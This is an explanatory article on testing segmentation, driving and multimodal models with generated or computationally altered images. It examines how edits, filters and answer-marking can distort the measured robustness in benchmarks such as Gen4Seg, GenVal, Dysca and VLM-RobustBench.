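Suppose a generator adds snow to a street and also moves the kerb 10 pixels into the road. In one row of the picture, the old map has 600 pixels of road and 40 of pavement, but the new picture shows 590 and 50. A model that reads the new picture perfectly scores 590/600, or 98%, for the road and only 40/50, or 80%, for the pavement. Thin objects suffer more. If an object $w$ pixels wide moves sideways by $d$ pixels, a perfect model scores

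$$\frac{w-d}{w+d}$$

so a pole six pixels wide that moves by two pixels scores 50%. Poles count as much as roads in the mIoU, so a few displaced poles can look like a serious weakness in the model.

A steering command stays correct if the redrawn image moves poles and houses, but not if the road bends the wrong way. The correct command also depends on things a camera image shows only indirectly, such as how well the tyres grip.

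### Keeping the edges in place

Gen4Seg, the pipeline in *Benchmarking Semantic Segmentation Models via Appearance and Geometry Attribute Editing*, edits real photographs so that their label maps can be reused. A multimodal model, LLaVA, describes the photograph, and a language model, LLaMA 3, changes one detail of the description, such as adding a heavy downpour to "Two sheep lying in the grass". The pipeline then inverts the photograph into noise and runs the generator twice from that noise, once with the original description and once with the edited one. During part of the process, it copies features and self-attention from the original run into the edited run, as Plug-and-Play does.

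For edits to a single object, such as a new colour, the pipeline adds mask guidance. It takes the object's outline $M$ from the label map and checks whether the edited words influence the picture there. Let $A_{in}$ be the attention between position $i$ and word $n$, and let $S$ be the set of edited words. The pipeline computes

$$\mathcal{L} = \left(1 - \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i \in M}\frac{\sum_{j \in S} A_{ij}}{\sum_n A_{in}}\right)^2$$

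which is zero if the edited words receive all the attention inside the outline. It then nudges the unfinished picture $z^*$ in the direction that lowers $\mathcal{L}$.

The formula puts no direct penalty on attention outside the outline, so a new colour can still leak into the background. Blending deals with this. At every step, the pipeline replaces everything outside the outline with the matching part of the plain run, $z$:

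$$z^* \leftarrow M \odot z^* + (1-M) \odot z$$

ControlNet, which receives the label map, also pushes the generator to respect the boundaries between classes.

The team tested these parts on object edits, using a distance between image features to measure how much the structure had changed. The distance was 0.052 without any of them, 0.048 with ControlNet alone, 0.036 with mask guidance alone, 0.010 with blending alone and 0.005 with all three. Most of the protection therefore came from blending, which can't help with weather or style edits because they cover the whole picture and leave nothing outside the mask to restore. Those edits don't use mask guidance either, so they have to rely on the copied features and ControlNet, and the figure of 0.005 doesn't apply to them.

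### What the reconstruction control measures

The team used the pipeline to build two test sets, Pascal-EA and COCO-EA, from established collections of everyday photographs, and ran 13 segmentation models on them. The table gives the average mIoU.

| Version of the pictures | Pascal-EA | COCO-EA |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 84.4 | 44.6 |
| Reconstructed, no change requested | 83.2 | 43.9 |
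| Colour of an object | 80.5 | 41.9 |
| Weather | 79.6 | 37.5 |
| Style | 76.2 | 35.6 |
| Material of an object | 60.0 | 39.2 |

In the second row, a reconstruction control, the generator alone lowers the models' scores on Pascal-EA by 1.2 points. Changed weather lowers them by 4.8 points relative to the original photographs. About a quarter of that drop comes from the generator, so the remaining 3.6 points are a better estimate of the effect of the weather edit. The same correction reduces the drop for style from 8.3 points to 7.0.

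The control can't remove unintended changes caused by the request itself. If the generator moves a kerb while adding snow, the whole resulting drop in score is counted as an effect of snow, so the 3.6 points may still include label errors.

Other choices probably made the test easier. The team kept only photographs in which the largest object fills more than a fifth of the frame, left out people and animals facing the camera because the generator spoils their faces, and selected the best results by hand. Pascal-EA has 805 images with changes of colour, material, weather or style. As the formula for a displaced object shows, the same shift matters less for a large object, so these scores are weak evidence about distant poles in a snowy street.

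The team concludes that all the models are most vulnerable to changes of material. On Pascal-EA, material changes clearly lower the average most, but on COCO-EA, changes of weather and style both lower it more. Some of the material edits also make the original label questionable, as with the plush-toy lion. One example turns an aeroplane into a wooden model of an aeroplane, which a segmentation model could reasonably not mark as "aeroplane".

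### Dropping doubtful pixels

Gen4Seg filters its pictures in two stages. The first uses CLIP to discard whole pictures that don't match the new description, have changed in a different direction from the text, or no longer resemble the original. The second looks for single pixels whose label may be wrong. It uses another segmentation model, UperNet, which learned from real photographs. For each pixel, the filter computes UperNet's loss,

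$$Y = -\ln q$$

where $q$ is the probability that UperNet gives to the class on the old map. It compares $Y$ with $\ell$, the average loss for that class on real photographs, and drops the pixel from the test if

$$Y > 2\ell \quad \text{or} \quad Y < \ell/2$$

If adding snow to the image has moved the kerb into the road, UperNet will probably predict pavement where the label map has road. The loss is high, and the filter correctly removes those pixels. But the loss is just as high if the kerb is in the right place and UperNet fails to recognise the road under the snow, so the filter also removes the kind of failure that the test should reveal.

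The upper limit is quite strict. When a model picks the wrong class for a pixel, it has given the right class a probability below 50%, so the loss is above 0.69. For any class with an average loss below 0.35, the filter removes every pixel that UperNet gets wrong, whatever caused the error.

For example, suppose that 2% of the pixels in a set of snow scenes have wrong labels, and that UperNet misreads another 8% because of the snow. The filter drops all 10%. A tested model also misreads 8% of the pixels because of the snow, and makes the same mistake as UperNet on three quarters of them. Its true accuracy on correctly labelled pixels is 90/98, or 92%. Without the filter it would score 90%, which is two points too low because of the wrong labels. With the filter it scores 88/90, or 98%, which is six points too high.

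The team expected some of this and chose a factor of two "to prevent excessive filtering". It also tried other models in place of UperNet. When the team discarded every picture with more than a tenth of its area flagged, using the strongest of these models, Mask2Former, removed 23 of 200 pictures instead of 14, and the remaining pictures matched their descriptions slightly better. A better match doesn't show that the pixel labels are right, or how many real failures the filter removed. People could check this by relabelling a sample of the dropped pixels.

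The lower limit removes pixels on which UperNet does unusually well. Because a trained model is very sure of most pixels in an ordinary picture, the rule as written would probably delete most of the test set. But only 14 of 200 pictures had more than a tenth of their area flagged, so the team may have applied the limit differently from how the formula describes it.

### Whether generated streets rank models correctly

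*Reliability in Semantic Segmentation* (Loiseau, Vu and colleagues, 2023) presents GenVal, which constrains layout less tightly. Its generator is a ControlNet trained on Cityscapes street photographs and their label maps. To make a snow scene, the generator starts from pure noise and receives only a label map and a caption ending in "in snow", without the original photograph. The Gen4Seg team shows examples in which GenVal changed the layout of the street, and attributes this to the missing photograph.

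Loiseau and colleagues nevertheless checked the scores against real bad weather, which most makers of such tests have not done. They tested 40 segmentation models, all trained only on Cityscapes, on the generated streets and on real ones. The real photographs came from ACDC for weather and night, and from an Indian collection for a change of country. The table shows the correlation between the two sets of mIoU scores.

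| Source of the test pictures | Night | Rain | Snow | Fog | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenVal with Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| GenVal with the larger SDXL | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Older GAN, trained on real bad weather | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.81 | – | – |
| Fog simulated from physics | – | – | – | 0.82 | – |

Models that did well on generated bad weather tended to do well in real bad weather. With 40 models, the true correlation behind a measured 0.85 could plausibly be anywhere from 0.73 to 0.92, so most of the differences between generators are too small to interpret.

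A good model may do well everywhere, so the team also correlated the real scores with scores on unedited Cityscapes photographs. In fog, the correlation for the unedited photographs was 0.78, so the fog from Stable Diffusion 1.5 added nothing to the prediction. At night, it was less than half the 0.85 for the generated scenes. Generated scenes were most useful where the real conditions differed most from the training data.

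These results don't show that the labels are right. If displaced kerbs and poles lowered every model's score by five points, the ranking would stay the same, although every score would be too low. The ranking could be wrong if the errors affected models differently. For instance, a model that traces poles exactly would lose more points from a displaced pole than one that misses poles anyway.

The correlations for single classes are much weaker. In snow they were 0.78 for cars and 0.60 for roads, but 0.29 for poles and 0.17 for the sky, so GenVal is not a reliable guide to which model best finds poles in snow. Displaced edges could explain the low correlation for poles, but hardly the one for the sky, and at night the correlation for poles was 0.75.

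It is also unclear how much generated snow improves on simple computed snow. Agnihotri and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between scores on computed and real snow, and *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), which also used models trained on Cityscapes, reports a strong correlation for snow and a weak one for fog. These correlations can depend heavily on which models are compared. For computed fog, the correlation was 0.35 in Agnihotri and colleagues' study but 0.70 across the 40 models of Loiseau and colleagues. A fair comparison would therefore test the same models on generated and computed snow.

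If a perfect edit covers the pavement with snow, the old label map still marks those pixels as pavement. Loiseau and colleagues point out that whether this label is correct depends on the annotation rules. ACDC's annotators looked at clear pictures of the same places to see what lay behind the snow, and marked ambiguous areas as such. By that rule, the old map is still correct where the snow is thin. GenVal uses the same rule but has no way to mark ambiguous areas, so models lose points for pixels that no one could label from the picture alone.

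### Repainting the view inside a simulator

If a driving system steers slightly too far to the left, its next camera picture shows the road from a different position, which a test on stored pictures can't reproduce. Baresi and colleagues therefore put the generator inside a driving simulator. The simulator draws the view from the car's camera, and the generator repaints it to show, for example, a dust storm. The driving system receives the repainted picture and returns a steering command. The simulator then moves the car according to its own physics and draws the next view.

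Here, the simulator tracks the road's position and records a failure when the car leaves its lane or hits something, rather than comparing the steering angle with a stored label. This result is valid only if the repainted road has the same shape as the simulated one. If the generator paints a left-hand bend over a straight road, a system that correctly follows the picture will drive off the simulated road, and the test will wrongly count this as the system's error.

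To prevent this, the team uses a segmentation network to mark the road in the original and repainted views, then compares the two shapes with a measure called OC-TSS, which runs from 0 to 1. The team discards any picture that scores below 0.9, a threshold it chose after comparing 150 simulator pictures of straight roads, left turns and right turns. About 48% of instruction-edited pictures failed the check, compared with 12% for inpainting with a second pass and less than 1% for plain inpainting, which protects the road's pixels.

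The team then showed people 108 pairs of pictures, half of which OC-TSS had accepted, and asked whether both roads had the same shape and direction. At least two thirds of the participants agreed on 87 pairs:

| | People: same road | People: different road |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted by OC-TSS | 48 | 3 |
| Rejected by OC-TSS | 16 | 20 |

Baresi and colleagues report that 3% of pictures were wrongly accepted, which is 3 out of all 87 pairs. For a test, the share of accepted pictures that are bad matters more, and that is 3 out of 51, or 6%. With so few pictures, the true figure could be anywhere from about 1% to 16%. The 6% also combines all three editing methods, and the method that fails the check most often probably has a higher share of bad pictures among those that pass.

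OC-TSS also rejected 16 of the 64 pairs in which people saw the same road. Like the pixel filter in Gen4Seg, it depends on a network that has to recognise what is in the redrawn picture. If that network can't find the road in a dust storm, OC-TSS may discard a correct picture because it is difficult.

Diffusion models need between 0.9 and 2.2 seconds for each picture and may produce different trees in every frame, so the team trained smaller networks to imitate them, a technique called distillation. Each combination of condition and editing method had its own CycleGAN, an older type of image translator, trained on 2,000 pairs of original and repainted views. The small network takes 12 milliseconds per picture, and repainting lengthened a test drive from 15.7 to 16.0 minutes. However, people checked the road shape only in pictures from the diffusion models, and a CycleGAN may introduce new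 mistakes. Because it alters similar views in similar ways, it could distort the same bend on every lap, and a long run of bad frames could push a car off the road even though a single one is unlikely to.

### The 600 failures

Four lane-keeping systems drove through nine conditions, each repainted by three methods. These 108 simulations produced 600 failures, which divide up as follows:

| Method | Sunny, summer, afternoon | Autumn, desert, winter | Dust storm, forest, night | Total |
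|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction editing | 35 | 124 | 252 | 411 |
| Inpainting | 12 | 24 | 61 | 97 |
| Inpainting with second pass | 22 | 20 | 50 | 92 |
| All methods | 69 | 168 | 363 | 600 |

Baresi and colleagues describe this as 20 times as many failures as occurred under the simulator's own conditions. Part of the difference comes from driving more tests, because the comparison is between totals and the simulator offers only a few kinds of weather and times of day. The total can also count the same fault many times, since a system can leave the road repeatedly at the same bend.

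Instruction editing produced more than two thirds of the failures, but the other two methods produced 189, so failures aren't limited to the least realistic pictures.

The experiment has no reconstruction control, so it doesn't separate failures caused by repainting from those caused by the new conditions. One could train a small network to repaint the simulator's view without changing the conditions, then count how often the systems fail. The familiar conditions in the first column are a rough substitute, because sunshine and summer shouldn't trouble a system that learned in similar scenes. They led to 69 failures in 36 drives. If repainting alone caused failures at that rate in all 108 drives, it would account for 207 of the 600 failures. For the two inpainting methods, it would account for 102 of 189, more than half. These estimates are probably too high, since even a summer edit replaces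 the scenery.

The team also tried the method in a more complex simulator, CARLA, with InterFuser, which drives through city traffic using three cameras and lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. InterFuser committed no offences without repainting, but ran 25 red lights and hit three vehicles with it. During inpainting the team protected the traffic lights, vehicles, pedestrians and signs, and OC-TSS checked the shape of each. But the small network redraws the whole picture, and a traffic light has the same outline whether it is red or green. If the network dulled the red lamp, OC-TSS would not have detected the change, and running the light would not be InterFuser's error. Someone would have to look at the pictures from the 25 violations to rule this out.

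### How snow changes the correct driving

Snow can make the old driving wrong even if every kerb stays in place. The highest speed at which a car can take a flat bend of radius $r$ is

$$v_{\max} = \sqrt{\mu g r}$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity and $\mu$ measures the tyres' grip. Take a bend with a radius of 50 metres, with $\mu$ at 0.8 on dry asphalt and 0.2 on packed snow. The limit falls from about 71 to 36 kilometres per hour. Well below the limit, the steering angle that follows the bend is nearly the same on both surfaces. Close to it, the front tyres slip, and the angle that worked on a dry road sends the car wide. The correct speed changes much earlier. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) describes how the company's driverless cars adjust their speed, acceleration and braking when they detect less grip.

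A test that changes only the image can therefore penalise a system for sensibly slowing down in snow, because this departs from the recorded driving. It can also pass a system that takes the bend at full speed, because the simulated road is still dry, although the car would slide off a real snowy road.

This matters because Baresi and colleagues included "winter" among the 52 conditions they treated as preserving the correct driving, and among the nine they tested. Plain inpainting should keep any snow on the verges, but instruction editing can also put it on the road. The results count winter, autumn and desert together, with 168 failures across the three, so excluding winter would still leave at least 432 failures.

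### Generated driving worlds and rules for virtual tests

Newer systems generate the whole drive. Waymo (2026) announced the Waymo World Model in February, built on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive 3D environments. Waymo's model produces matching camera and lidar data, whereas the CARLA experiment repainted the camera images and left the lidar data as it was in clear weather. Engineers can control the car's actions, the road layout and the other road users, and can change the weather or time of day with a written instruction. They can also start from an ordinary dashcam video. The demonstrations include the Golden Gate Bridge in light snow and a snow-covered street lined with palm trees.

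The announcement offers these clips as evidence of realism. It gives no figures for how often the lanes stay in place when the weather is changed, no comparison of the car's behaviour in generated and real snow, and no information on whether generated snow reduces the car's simulated grip. Waymo may well have such measurements, since it has driven tens of thousands of miles in snow and could generate the same drives for comparison. Without published results, outsiders can't tell whether a failure in a generated world would also happen on a real road.

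Wayve, a British developer of driving systems, makes a stronger claim for its world model, GAIA-3. According to Autonomous Vehicle International, the company says that early studies show simulated tests closely matching real driving results, and that the rejection rate of synthetic tests has fallen fivefold. The rate could have fallen from 50% to 10% or from 5% to 1%, so the share of tests still rejected is unclear. Wayve is also working with the University of Warwick on DriveSafeSim, a project funded by the UK government. EVMagz reports that the project aims to find out whether models like GAIA-3 can be used in formal safety evaluations, so that question is still open.

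Regulators have begun to ask for this kind of evidence. In June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers must ensure that their test environments, including virtual ones, meet strict credibility criteria. The rules also call for tests on closed tracks and real roads, so simulation alone is not enough. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft relied on an overall safety case rather than explicit performance metrics.

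A proposed amendment from the same month, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain. A manufacturer using a pipeline like that of Baresi and colleagues would have to report that the simulated road keeps its dry grip when the images show snow, that the lidar data still represents clear weather, and that people saw a different road in 3 of 51 accepted pictures.

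## Multimodal models: when the correct answer survives the redrawing

A chat model can answer many questions about the same picture, and an edit may keep some of the answers correct while making others wrong. If a generator turns a photograph of a fox in a meadow into a snow scene, "red fox" still answers "What animal is this?", but "green" no longer answers "What colour is the ground?" Researchers therefore have to check each question separately. If $A(x', q)$ is the set of correct answers to question $q$ about the redrawn picture $x'$, the old answer $y_q$ can stay in the test only if

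$$y_q \in A(x', q)$$

### One photograph, five questions

Suppose a photograph shows a red fox facing left in a green summer meadow, in front of a fence with six posts. A generator adds heavy snow and makes no mistakes.

| Question | Old answer | After the snow edit |
|---|---|---|
| What animal is this? | A red fox | Still correct |
| Which way is it facing? | Left | Still correct |
| How many fence posts are there? | Six | Correct only if all six are still visible |
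| What colour is the ground? | Green | Wrong, because the ground is now white |
| What season is it? | Summer | Wrong, and the new answer is probably "winter" |

A generator could also make the first three answers wrong by mistakenly drawing an Arctic fox, turning the animal round or adding a post. Even if the edit is perfect, a model that answers correctly from the new picture scores at most 60% against the old answers. A model that makes little use of the picture and assumes that meadows are green would do better on the fourth question.

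If the edit changes the correct answer to a share $c$ of the questions, the measured accuracy drop is

$$D = (1-c)\,d + c\,(a_0 - b)$$

Here $d$ is the real loss on the unaffected questions, $a_0$ is the model's accuracy on the affected questions before the edit, and $b$ is the share of affected questions to which it still gives the old answer. If $c$ is 40%, $a_0$ is 95% and $b$ is 5%, a model with no real loss from the snow appears to lose 36 points.

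The simplest fix is to remove the affected questions from both versions of the test. Researchers could instead replace "green" with "white", but the question would then measure whether the model detects the snow rather than whether it performs well despite the snow. It would still help check that the edit is visible.

People can find the affected questions by answering them from the altered pictures. *WOVEN* (2026), a project on visual world modelling, reports such a check, in which three people saw the same frames, questions and answer options as the models. They gave the expected answer to 98.7% of 500 questions about pictures with an altered appearance and 97.3% of 500 about pictures with altered geometry. If an alteration had made the expected answer wrong, people would normally have been marked wrong on that question, so outdated answers could explain little more than one percentage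 point of a model's loss on the appearance questions.

Researchers can also keep the question fixed without using a generator. *Evaluating Latent Knowledge Stability in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) pairs natural close and distant views of the same thing with an unchanged question. It gives examples from 15 models in which the model answers correctly for one view and wrongly for the other. These are selected examples, so they do not show how often such failures happen.

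### Answers taken from the prompt

*Dysca* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for multimodal models, avoids outdated answers by generating every picture from scratch. Each prompt combines an object, an attribute, a background and one of 51 styles, and the image generator is usually Stable Diffusion XL. The questions and answers are built from the same parts. For a prompt describing a white kettle on a lawn, a question might be what the object is or whether the kettle is yellow. One background is snow-covered ground, so the expected answer about the background in those pictures already includes the snow.

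The released set has 617,000 questions about 289,000 images, in 20 subject areas such as animals, colours, actions and films. The answers are correct only if the generator drew what the prompt described, so the team cleaned the data in four steps:

1. They removed objects and attributes that are difficult to generate, along with backgrounds and styles that strongly affect what the picture shows.
2. They used CLIP to discard images that matched their prompts poorly, and a text reader to discard images with misspelled writing.
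3. They had six of the best multimodal models answer the questions, and removed those that the models got wrong or for which they found no correct option.
4. They looked for patterns among the errors and removed the words that caused them.

Together, these steps removed nearly 40% of the samples. The team reports that nearly all the questions discarded in the third step were faulty. But the remaining questions may still contain errors that the models failed to detect, and discarding any hard but correct questions would have made the test easier for these six models.

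The team reports the effect of style as a variance, the average squared distance between a model's score in each style and its mean score across the styles. The square root of this number gives a typical deviation in points:

| Model | Overall score | Score without the picture | Typical deviation between styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4V | 82.1 | 35.1 | 0.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 77.8 | 34.6 | 1.3 |
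| GPT-4o | 75.7 | 35.0 | 1.4 |
| BLIP2 (Flan-T5-XL) | 65.3 | 35.4 | 2.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5 (13B) | 59.2 | 35.2 | 2.8 |
| MiniGPT-4 (Vicuna-7B) | 41.4 | 35.4 | 1.3 |

For the stronger models, style made little difference on average, but a single difficult style could still stand out. GPT-4o's scores had a variance of 1.9 across 51 styles, which allows one style to lie almost 10 points below the mean. The cleaning probably also removed some of the most difficult styles and questions.

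A small deviation isn't always a sign of robustness. MiniGPT-4 varies as little as Gemini 1.5 Pro, but it scores only six points higher with the picture than without it. Its score depends so little on the pictures that changing their style has little effect.

To test whether generated images give realistic results, the team compared Dysca's ranking of models with the rankings from three benchmarks that don't use generated images. The rank correlations were 0.70 for MMBench, 0.90 for OCRBench and 0.46 for SeedBench-2, which contains only realistic pictures. When the team used only Dysca's realistic styles, the correlation with SeedBench-2 rose to 0.64. The team takes this as proof that synthetic tests are valid, but it seems to have compared only a few models. A comparison of just five models can produce the values for MMBench and OCRBench, and about 12% of random orderings of five models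 would reach 0.70 or more.

### How marking errors can look like fragility

Asked what animal a picture shows, a chat model may answer "a fox", "a vixen" or "This appears to be a cartoon character", and someone or something has to decide whether the reply is correct. If the model is right about a share $a$ of the pictures and the marking method recognises a share $r$ of its correct replies, the measured accuracy is about $a \cdot r$, provided that the method accepts no wrong ones. The accuracy drop is then

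$$D = a_0 r_0 - a_s r_s$$

where $0$ stands for the unshifted pictures and $s$ for the shifted ones. Suppose a model recognises the fox in 90% of the photographs and 90% of the cartoons. With photographs it replies "a red fox", and the marking method recognises 98% of its correct answers. With cartoons it talks about the drawing first, and the method recognises only 90%. The model appears to lose 7.2 points, although it sees the fox equally well in both.

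Dysca limits this problem by asking for an option letter in most of its questions. A program looks for the letter in the reply. If it finds none, it picks the option with the smallest Levenshtein distance from the reply, which is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one into the other. This measure ignores meaning, so if the options include "fox" and "hen" and the model replies "vixen", the program would choose "hen", which takes three changes instead of four.

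The letter a model chooses can also be misleading. In one example from Dysca, MiniGPT-4 is asked what a person is doing and chooses "driving a car". It then explains that the person is riding a wave on a surfboard, which is correct and was one of the other options. Qwen-VL-Chat rejects the statement that a man is practising tai chi, then explains that the picture shows a man practising tai chi. Both answers are wrong, but they are poor evidence that the models failed to recognise what the pictures show.

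The format of a question can affect a model's score much more than the style of the picture. Dysca rescaled the scores so that guessing gives 0 and a perfect result 100, then measured the gap between true-or-false and multiple-choice questions. Its published figures correspond to a gap of about 16 points for GPT-4o and 42 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. A benchmark that used one format for photographs and another for cartoons could therefore show a large drop for Gemini even if style had no effect.

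For free-form questions, Dysca asks the model to describe the picture and measures how similar the description is to the original prompt. The prompt includes the style, so a model that recognises a fox but calls a manga picture "a drawing" may lose marks for the style alone. Researchers would have to mark the object and the style separately to distinguish style errors from object errors. People could also re-mark a random sample of replies from both the shifted and the unshifted pictures to estimate $r_0$ and $r_s$.

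### Chat models on ImageNet-D

In ImageNet-D, Zhang and colleagues avoided having to mark free-form answers by asking a two-option question. All four chat models did worse on the ImageNet-D images than on ImageNet photographs, but these results date from 2024 and the models are now old.

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-D | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 79.3% | 49.7% | 29.7 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 88.8% | 72.0% | 16.8 |
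| LLaVA-1.5 | 89.1% | 72.0% | 17.1 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 85.8% | 64.8% | 21.1 |

Guessing between two options gives a score of about 50%, so LLaVA did no better than chance overall. On objects made of unusual materials it scored 36.3%, so it chose the wrong option more often than the right one. Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* that LLaVA uses CLIP's image encoder. ImageNet-D contains only pictures that several versions of CLIP got wrong, and CLIP also supplied the wrong option, so LLaVA may have inherited the mistakes for which the pictures were chosen. This can't be the whole explanation, because LLaVA-1.5 also uses a CLIP encoder and did as well as MiniGPT-4, which uses a different one.

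The order of the options may also have contributed. The prompt printed by Zhang and colleagues lists the correct category first. If they never changed this order, a model's preference for the first or second option would affect its score. The Dysca team shuffled its options for this reason.

As with the classifiers, selecting difficult images could account for much of the drops. On the ordinary ImageNet photographs that Zhang and colleagues selected as a control, LLaVA scored 41.4% and MiniGPT-4 65.2%, so selection alone had lowered LLaVA's score by 38 points and MiniGPT-4's by almost 24.

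### Whether CNS-Bench favours CLIP

On CNS-Bench, which doesn't select pictures for being hard, CLIP looks much more robust. Its ViT-L/14 version falls only from 87% on unshifted pictures to 82% at the strongest scale. Dünkel and colleagues tested six versions of CLIP, four of which appear here beside two other models:

| Model | ImageNet photographs | Generated, no shift | Generated, scale 2.5 | Relative corruption error |
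|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 55.0% | 81% | 67% | 0.587 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 62.6% | 87% | 77% | 0.591 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 67.7% | 87% | 81% | 0.230 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 75.0% | 87% | 82% | 0.228 |
| DINOv2-L | 86.4% | 92% | 86% | 0.349 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 83.8% | 93% | 79% | 0.686 |

CLIP could have an unfair advantage if Stable Diffusion, which uses the same type of text encoder, generates foxes that closely match CLIP's representation of a fox. The unshifted pictures show little sign of this. CLIP ViT-B/16 scores 19 points higher on them than on ImageNet photographs, but ResNet-18, an ordinary classifier with no connection to CLIP, also gains about 19, rising from 71.5% to 90%.

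The filter is a more serious concern because three of its four checks use CLIP. In the team's labelled collection, it removed 12% of the good images. If it removed the same share at scale 2.5, and CLIP ViT-L/14 would have misclassified all of them, the model's accuracy on all the good images would be 0.88 × 82%, or 72%. Its drop would then be 15 points, about as large as ConvNeXt's. The assumption is extreme, and ConvNeXt would also have failed on some of the discarded images, but the filter could account for a substantial part of CLIP's lead.

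The differences between the CLIP versions are also suspicious. ViT-B/16 has almost the same relative error as the much larger ViT-L/14, while the error of ViT-B/32 is more than twice as high. Dünkel and colleagues used ViT-B/16 to score pictures for their labelled collection. If the filter also used ViT-B/16, it may have favoured that model, which would explain the unusually good result. The result could also be due to ViT-B/16 dividing pictures into smaller patches than ViT-B/32, so that it captures more detail.

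Part of CLIP's robustness seems to be genuine, because it also appears on real photographs. Zhang and colleagues found that CLIP ViT-B/16 scored 54.9% on ObjectNet, whose photographs were neither generated nor filtered with CLIP, down from 68.0% on ImageNet. An ordinary ViT-B/16 fell much further, from 72.1% to 34.8%. CLIP probably loses less accuracy than most ImageNet classifiers under style and weather shifts, but a drop of only five points may understate its loss.

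### Prompts that evolve to cause errors

*Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia and colleagues, April 2026) tested 22 models on several collections of images. One collection contains pictures of ten kinds of animal made by a recent generator, Z-Image. CLIP did badly on these, naming the animal correctly in 38.25% of them, where guessing would give 10%. SigLIP2, a newer model of the same general type, was the most robust across nearly all the collections.

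The prompts were designed to cause errors. For each animal, the team started with 20 prompts and used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the most successful candidates, for eight generations. The algorithm favoured prompts whose pictures a target classifier got wrong:

$$\mathrm{ASR}(p) = \frac{\#\{f(G(p)) \neq y\}}{\#\{G(p)\}}$$

Here $G(p)$ is the pictures the generator draws from prompt $p$, $f$ is the target classifier and $y$ is the animal. The final prompts misled the target classifier more than 84% of the time. One example is a prompt for two green dogs wearing clothes and stretching on a foggy day.

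Like the searches of Maryam and colleagues, this one can count a picture of the wrong animal as a success. To prevent this, the algorithm also rewarded pictures that CLIP scored as similar to a description such as "a photo of a cat", but this automatic check can miss a wrong animal. Even if every label is correct, the 38.25% doesn't measure the effect of fog, because the prompts can also change the animals' colour, number, clothing and pose.

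Jia and colleagues also tested models on questions about these pictures. They had GPT-4o write both the questions and the answers. This avoids reusing answers from before the pictures were edited, but if GPT-4o misreads a picture, such as one of a green dog in fog, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong. SigLIP2 again held up comparatively well, while one group of BLIP2 models did much worse than on ordinary photographs.

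### Computed corruptions

In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) altered images computationally instead of using an image generator. They applied 49 changes, including snow, fog, blur and rotation, to the images in two existing sets of questions. Most changes had three strengths, which gave 133 versions of each set. They tested 11 openly available models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3 families, and based their main comparisons on nine of them.

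On MMBench, where answers depend heavily on the picture, most of the mild changes lowered a model's accuracy by no more than one point. The larger drops came mainly from changes to the image's spatial structure. Severe darkening lowered accuracy by an average of 1.6 points, but a mild "glass blur", which shuffles nearby pixels, lowered it by 8.1. The most harmful changes, which resampled or warped the picture, lowered it by up to 34 points.

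This matters for redrawn images because Stable Diffusion rebuilds every picture from a compressed version, which can distort fine details even when no change is requested. If multimodal models are as sensitive to small distortions as these results suggest, some of the loss that researchers attribute to snow may come from the reconstruction. So a reconstruction control is at least as important for multimodal models as for ordinary classifiers.

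Computed changes can also make the expected answers wrong. Saxena and colleagues kept the same answers for every version of a picture, including mirrored and colour-inverted ones. But a fox that faces left in the original faces right in the mirror image, and inverting the colours changes the correct answer to any question about colour. Mirroring lowered accuracy on MMBench by 6.9 points from an average of about 88%, a drop that could be explained entirely by wrong expected answers if 8% of the questions depended on left and right. The team attributes the 10.1 points lost through colour inversion to models' reliance on absolute colours, but some of the loss may come from expected answers that the inversion made wrong.

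The study also measures how much each model needs the picture at all. Visual gain is the model's accuracy with the original picture minus its accuracy with no picture, and the relative corruption error (RCE) expresses the accuracy drop $\Delta$ as a share of this gain:

$$\mathrm{RCE} = \frac{\Delta}{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\varnothing}} \times 100\%$$

Despite its name, this measure differs from the relative corruption error used in CNS-Bench. The average visual gain was 46.7 points on MMBench but 11.9 on MMMU-Pro, a set of university-level questions. A six-point drop therefore removes about an eighth of the pictures' average benefit on MMBench and half of it on MMMU-Pro. Anyone who redraws an existing question set's pictures should also run the test without pictures, because a small drop may only mean that the questions can largely be answered without them.

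### Newer models and repeated questions

GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro were the leading commercial models in Dysca, but much stronger ones have since replaced them, so their scores are a poor guide to models of late 2026. Lan and colleagues tested a Gemini 3.5 model on the pictures in SABRE, but these contain unexpected objects rather than new weather or styles.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how reliably 18 recent models answer easy questions, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Each of its 544 questions belongs to a family of four close variants, so its structure is similar to that of a redrawing test, though it doesn't test style or weather. The five best models answered 96–98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but succeeded consistently across a family only 85.8% of the time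 on average. Visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less there than on text.

The lower figure doesn't mean that the variants confused the models. A model with a 97% chance of answering each question correctly, independently of the others, would get all four right in

$$0.97^4 \approx 89\%$$

of families. Most of the fall therefore comes from requiring several correct answers at once. The same effect would occur with a series of redrawn images. If a model has a 97% chance of being right about each of six versions of a fox scene, it will fail on at least one of them in 17% of the series, even if the snow makes no difference.

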